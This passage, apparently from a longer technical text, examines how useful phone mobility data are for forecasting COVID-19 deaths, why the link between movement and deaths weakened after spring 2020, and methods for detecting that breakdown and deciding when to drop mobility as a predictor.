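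The gain from mobility also depends on how good the model is without it. The gains were very large in spring 2020, when the model without mobility could not detect that growth was slowing, and nearly absent in the tests by Guo and colleagues, where that model had deaths and hospital data. Forecasters would no longer rely on past deaths alone to predict deaths, so the useful question is what mobility adds when they already have cases and hospital admissions. Few researchers have tested this for deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues did so by removing mobility from DeepCOVID, and found that mobility helped, but their test covered only three months of 2020.

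Even in a well-designed ablation, the results depend on the order in which researchers add the inputs. For example, a model of deaths might have an error of 30% with epidemiological data, 27% after adding mobility and 26% after adding surveys as well. Mobility seems to reduce the error by three percentage points and surveys by one. But if the model with surveys and no mobility also had an error of 26%, the phone data would add nothing to the surveys. To find out, researchers have to remove mobility from the full model as well as add it to the simplest one. If the two results differ, the surveys may make the phone data unnecessary, which is useful to know before paying for it.

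## Detecting when movement stops predicting deaths

Mobility data improved forecasts in some months of the pandemic and not in others, so a predictor that improves forecasts in one season's ablation test can still make them worse in the next. Movement predicts deaths because more movement leads to more infections, and some infected people die. The relationship between movement and infections, or between infections and deaths, can change while the phone data look normal.

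### How each link can break

Phones record where people are, but not how close together they stand, whether they wear masks or how well the room is ventilated. If a restaurant moves its tables outdoors, the number of visits stays the same but fewer customers catch the virus. Immunity also lowers the number of infections per visit, and a more contagious variant raises it.

The second link is the infection fatality rate. Vaccines and better treatment lower it, and it also depends on the variant's severity and the age of the people infected. Suppose 0.2% of infected people under 65 die, compared with 5% of those aged 65 or over. If the older group's share of infections falls from 15% to 5%, the overall fatality rate falls from 0.92% to 0.44%, although nobody's individual risk has changed. In the model for the Virginia Department of Health, the fatality rate fell by a similar proportion, nearly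 half, by the summer of 2020.

In a hypothetical country, movement stays at its average and 100,000 people are infected every day, of whom 1% die. The fatality rate halves to 0.5% for everyone infected from day 0 onward. The delay from infection to death follows the bell curve centered on 23.5 days, and the forecaster uses the plain regression from the beginning with a = 0 and b = 1. Because movement does not change, each four-week forecast equals the number of deaths on the day the forecaster makes it.

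| Days after the change | Deaths per day | Forecast from 28 days earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 14 | 972 | 1,000 | +3% |
| 21 | 831 | 1,000 | +20% |
| 28 | 613 | 1,000 | +63% |
| 35 | 514 | 999 | +94% |
| 42 | 501 | 972 | +94% |
| 49 | 500 | 831 | +66% |
| 56 | 500 | 613 | +23% |

The forecast recovers only because the regression also uses recent deaths. A transmission model with a fixed fatality rate would keep predicting 1,000 deaths a day until someone refitted it. If the forecaster refitted it to deaths without changing the fatality rate, the model would estimate half the true number of infections.

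Refitting the regression can also go wrong. If movement happened to fall by 5 percentage points in the same weeks that deaths halved, the regression could attribute the whole drop in deaths to movement. The coefficient c would then rise from 0.01 to about 0.14, and the forecast would double the next time movement rose by 5 points.

### The fading link between movement and infection

In *Association between mobility patterns and COVID-19 transmission in the USA*, Badr, Du and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between movement and case growth in the 25 most affected US counties early in the pandemic. Two letters soon reported that this correlation had not lasted.

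*Associations between phone mobility data and COVID-19 cases* (Gatalo, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) used three measures from Unacast: distance traveled, visits to nonessential places and the density of encounters between people. Between March 27 and April 20, 2020, each had a correlation of around 0.6 with case growth across counties. From April 21 to July 22, the correlation was 0.11 or less for all three, so R² fell from about 36% to about 1%.

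The second letter came from Badr and Gardner, who had worked on the original study. In the text that Technology Times (2020) reprinted, they used SafeGraph data to extend the analysis to all affected US counties and to September 16, 2020. They also grouped counties by outbreak size and by whether cases were growing or declining. The strong relationship was absent after April, and they found no consistent relationship in any group. They warned that transmission models based on mobility alone would probably produce inaccurate forecasts.

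Kishore, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the reliability of mobility metrics from aggregated mobile phone data*, measured how much the relationship weakened. They compared movement in 1,396 US counties with weekly estimates of the reproduction number, derived from both cases and deaths. Their phone data covered March 1 to June 15, 2020, and came from Camber Systems, which combines data from several providers. They used a linear regression that allowed errors to be correlated from week to week within a county.

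Travel into a county had the strongest association with the reproduction number, with a coefficient of 0.757. After week 15 of the calendar year, in early April, the coefficient was lower by 0.442, which leaves 0.315. Both variables are in logarithms, so 10% more travel into a county would go with a reproduction number about 7.5% higher before the change and 3% higher after it. (The paper's own discussion gives 5% for the first period and does not explain the difference.)

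These coefficients apply only to the three most urban of the six county categories. The model fitted much worse in the three rural categories, both before and after week 15, so Kishore and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Outbreaks came later in rural counties, and people there may use different apps or share their location for different reasons. A forecaster who pools all counties would apply an urban relationship to places where it may never have held.

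Part of the decline may have occurred because the reproduction number was changing less. In the urban counties, its average logarithm fell by 0.24 in one week in March, a drop of about 21% in the number itself. From week 15 onward, the average logarithm never changed by more than 0.05 from week to week, while movement kept changing. The model's typical error was 0.226 on the same scale, so it could detect a change like the one in March but not the later ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *The relationship between human mobility measures and SAR-Cov-2 transmission*, Kishore, Taylor and colleagues also checked how well the model predicted the direction of change and whether the reproduction number was above 1. Both predictions became markedly worse after week 14.

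One measure, the average number of places where people spent at least five minutes, rose almost everywhere after restrictions began. Contrary to what one would expect, higher values were associated with less transmission. Kishore and colleagues suggest that people drove less and took more walks with their phones.

The clearest evidence based on deaths comes from 52 countries. Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, fitted this relationship to daily deaths up to October 2020:

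log R(t) = log R₀ − β · (1 − m(t))

R(t) is the reproduction number, R₀ is its value with normal movement, m(t) is movement relative to its pre-pandemic level in Apple and Google data, and β measures how strongly transmission responds to movement. In a second version of the model, R₀ and β could each change once, on a date that the model estimated. This version was clearly better in 42 of the 52 countries. In those countries, movement explained a median of 74% of the variation in transmission before the change and 30% after it.

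In the UK, the relationship between movement and transmission changed around the second half of May 2020. Before then, movement had to be 43% below normal to bring the reproduction number below 1, but afterward a reduction of 18% was enough. On October 25, movement was 15% below normal and the model's estimate of the reproduction number was 1.07. A forecaster still using the spring relationship would have expected much faster growth.

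Nouvellet and colleagues inferred transmission from deaths, so some of this change may come from a falling fatality rate rather than a weaker link between movement and transmission. If the fatality rate halves over ten weeks, deaths fall by about 6% relative to infections in each six-day round of transmission, and the reproduction number appears about 6% too low while the fatality rate is falling. That could explain a small part of the change, but not a fall in the UK threshold from 43% to 18%. Studies based on cases found the same weakening, which also suggests that the link between movement and transmission changed.

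The reason the first link weakened is less clear. The first explanation Kishore and colleagues list is that masks and distancing made each trip less risky. Badr and Gardner think the early correlation was probably inflated because people adopted many other precautions in the same weeks as they stopped traveling, so movement never mattered as much as it seemed to. Under either explanation, the early correlation is useful to forecasters while travel and other precautions change together, but it becomes misleading once people start going out again and keep wearing masks.

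### Measures that may hold up longer

Contact between people is more directly related to the spread of the virus than movement is. *Characterizing collective physical distancing in the U.S. during the first nine months*, the study that followed a fixed panel of 5.5 million phones, measured both. It counted a contact when two phones were in the same cell of about 38 by 20 meters for at least 15 minutes, outside their owners' homes and workplaces.

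Movement and contacts both fell sharply in spring 2020. By early July, the distance people ranged in a day was back to about 95% of normal, but the number of contacts was still 40% to 50% below normal. In the earlier SEIR example, the reproduction number with normal behavior was 1.96. By July it would have been about 1.86 if transmission were proportional to movement, but only about 1.08 if it were proportional to contacts.

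The contact measures were also correlated with the number of new deaths reported 37 to 44 days later. This matches the 38 to 44 days from exposure to reported death that the researchers expected from CDC estimates. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the researchers chose the lag that gave the highest correlation and their data, from April 30 to November 5, contain only a few turning points. They did not report how well movement alone would have predicted deaths, or whether adding contacts improved on predictions from past deaths.

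Other evidence on contact is mixed. Delussu and colleagues found that contact rates were informative about deaths in more European provinces than movement was, but Gatalo and colleagues found that encounter density lost its predictive value as quickly as the other two measures they tested. Contact data do not record masks, ventilation or immunity, and this version leaves out homes and workplaces.

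Contact measures are also harder to use, because researchers need individual location records to calculate them and the results depend heavily on panel size. A panel of 5.5 million phones covers fewer than 2% of Americans, so it misses almost all of their contacts. If half of the phones disappeared, the remaining ones would each record about half as many contacts, even if people behaved as before. A mobility index built from shares of phones does not have this problem.

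Forecasters can roughly predict when flows between places will stop being useful. Pullano and colleagues put SafeGraph's flows between US counties into a transmission model and compared the virus's predicted arrival in each county with the date the county reached 10 cases, after correcting for undetected infections. During the first weeks, the model with real flows predicted arrivals better than the same model with random links between counties. After the virus had spread widely in March 2020, the two did about equally well.

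Flows that stayed fixed throughout did almost as well as flows that changed over time, so a forecaster could use an old flow table instead of waiting for new data. The level of geographic detail mattered more. When Pullano and colleagues averaged the links within states, federal health regions or 104 clusters of closely connected counties, none of these versions did much better than random links, although their abstract describes the clusters as effective.

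The study covers the arrival of cases, not deaths, which would follow several weeks later. Still, each week a forecaster can count the areas the virus has not yet reached and remove the flows when few such areas remain, without waiting for the forecasts to fail. The same approach could work for a new variant, but the count would depend on genetic sequencing, which takes longer than ordinary testing and covers only some cases.

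### Re-estimating the coefficient

Forecasters have to look in the data for signs that movement has stopped predicting deaths. The simplest method is to re-estimate the coefficient on movement every week over a moving window, such as the most recent 13 weeks. The length of the window is hard to choose, because a long one mixes the old relationship with the new and a short one contains too little information.

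How much information a window contains depends on how much movement varied in it. The standard error of the coefficient, which measures its uncertainty, is roughly:

standard error = σ / (s · √n)

Here σ is the typical error of the regression, s is the standard deviation of movement and n is the number of weeks. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the window has 10 weeks. During a lockdown, when s is 20 percentage points, the standard error is about 0.003, so a coefficient of 0.01 is easy to distinguish from zero. In a calm period, when s is 4 points, the standard error is 0.016, and the same coefficient could not be distinguished from zero even though the relationship had not changed. A forecaster who drops mobility whenever its coefficient stops being significant would remove it in every calm period, just before the next sharp change in movement.

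Very short windows can also produce misleading correlations. In *Evaluating the association between COVID-19 transmission and mobility in omicron outbreaks*, Peng, Ainslie and colleagues (2025) calculated the correlation between movement and the reproduction number over 14-day windows in 91 outbreaks in Chinese cities in 2022. In almost every outbreak, the correlation came close to 1 at some point, and in 86% to 90% of them, depending on the measure of movement, it also fell below zero. A model with a constant correlation fitted worse than the alternatives in every outbreak. However, Peng and colleagues had averaged movement over seven days, so each window held only about two independent values. With so few, correlations near 1 or −1 are common even without a relationship, so some of the swings are probably noise. Three-week windows gave smoother results.

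The comparison between waves is more worrying for forecasters. In the 40 cities that had outbreaks in both halves of the year, the strength of the link between movement and infections in the first wave was almost unrelated to its strength in the second (correlation 0.08). These figures concern infections under strict controls, but they suggest that a coefficient from the last wave may be a poor guide to the next.

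Pooling states makes the estimate more precise without lengthening the window, although states with correlated data add less information than independent ones would. Pooling does not remove the delay in detecting a break. In a four-week forecast, the newest week in the window pairs this week's deaths with movement from four weeks ago, so ten weeks after a break, about half of a 13-week window still reflects the old relationship.

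### Letting the coefficient vary

Instead of discarding old data, a forecaster can keep the whole history and let the coefficient drift:

c(t) = c(t−1) + u(t)

The weekly change u(t) has mean zero and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, the coefficient never changes. If τ is 0.001, a coefficient of 0.01 typically drifts by about 0.005 in half a year. If τ is much larger, the coefficient follows errors in the death data. The forecaster can choose τ by testing several values on past forecasts, but this works only if the coefficient really changed at least once in that period.

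Jewell, Futoma and colleagues (2021) used a more restricted version in *It's complicated*, the Apple study mentioned earlier. They predicted the weekly growth of infections, estimated from cases, in 2,951 US counties from February 2020 to February 2021. They let the mobility coefficient differ across four 13-week periods and across metropolitan areas. The table shows the share of variation the models explained.

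| Coefficient for mobility | All counties | Northeast | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the country and the year | 16% | 19% | 12% |
| One value per period for the country | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| One value per metropolitan area for the year | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| One value per metropolitan area and period | 26% | 40% | 15% |

Letting the coefficient vary clearly improved the fit, especially in the Northeast, but even the most flexible model left about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. A constant coefficient made New York and Green Bay, Wisconsin, look very similar, although the link was strong in New York in the first half of the year and in Green Bay later.

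Making the model more flexible made its estimates less reliable. When Jewell and colleagues let the mobility coefficient change freely every month in one area, it swung widely. When they also let the effect of temperature vary, the model fitted the data almost perfectly, a sign that it was fitting noise. Including closely related Google categories separately produced a negative effect for shopping trips, as if more shopping reduced infections, so they used the first principal component of the six categories instead.

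A mobility coefficient that varies over time is better at fitting past data than at forecasting. Jewell and colleagues estimated each period's coefficient from the whole period, but a forecaster at the start of a period has only the previous period's value. Kishore and colleagues also let their coefficients change smoothly over time and found that this did not restore the relationship. When mobility is a weak predictor, a flexible model can only give it less weight, which keeps it from making the forecast worse but does not improve the forecast.

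### Comparing errors and dropping the predictor

The forecaster repeats the ablation every week, comparing death forecasts made with and without mobility, because a changed coefficient does not show whether mobility still helps. This needs no extra data, but a four-week forecast cannot be scored for at least four weeks, or longer if deaths are reported late. Two-week case forecasts can be compared the same way about two weeks sooner, but this tests only whether mobility still helps predict cases.

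The comparison would also miss the break in the example with the halved fatality rate. Movement was constant there, so the model without mobility would have made the same forecasts. To detect a change in the second link, the forecaster can track the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions from one or two weeks earlier. If better treatment halves deaths, this ratio also halves. If vaccines prevent admissions and deaths equally, it stays the same but the ratio of admissions to cases falls, which the forecaster can see before deaths change. Both ratios require reliable hospital data, and the second also changes when people get tested less often. The forecaster can then correct the death forecast by updating these ratios, without changing the mobility coefficient.

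It is best to set the rule for dropping mobility before the errors appear, because a few bad weeks are easy to explain away. One possible rule is to drop mobility when the model with it has a higher average WIS over recent weeks than the model without it. In the hypothetical example from the previous section, WIS was 56 without mobility and 52 with it. The table shows when the rule would drop mobility if WIS with mobility suddenly rose for forecasts made from week 0 onward, assuming deaths are reported one week late.

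| Score with mobility after the break | Eight-week average | Four-week average |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Week 7 | Week 6 |
| 58 | Week 10 | Week 7 |

At best, the forecaster publishes six forecasts with a predictor that no longer works before the rule removes it. The four-week average responds faster but will raise more false alarms, because consecutive forecasts overlap. A more gradual option is to average the two models and shift weight toward the one with the lower recent error. Either way, the response may come too late. Abrar and colleagues found that mobility improved case forecasts for only about two months in the summer of 2020, and a rule of this kind could take most of that time to detect the gain and just as long to detect its end.

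A vaccination campaign, a new variant or the end of a mask mandate is public knowledge weeks before it affects the death count, so a forecaster can widen the prediction intervals at once. It also makes sense to check whether the number of tracked phones has jumped before attributing a forecast error to behavior, because a change in the panel of phones can look just as if mobility has stopped predicting deaths.

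Mobility may become a useful predictor again after it has failed. Harris (2022), in *Mobility was a significant determinant of reported COVID-19 incidence*, found that movement was again related to cases in 111 of the most populous US counties during the Omicron surge that began in December 2021. A forecaster who drops mobility from the published forecast therefore has reason to keep scoring the version that includes it, and to restore mobility if that version is clearly better for several weeks. This means continuing to pay for data that the published forecast does not use.
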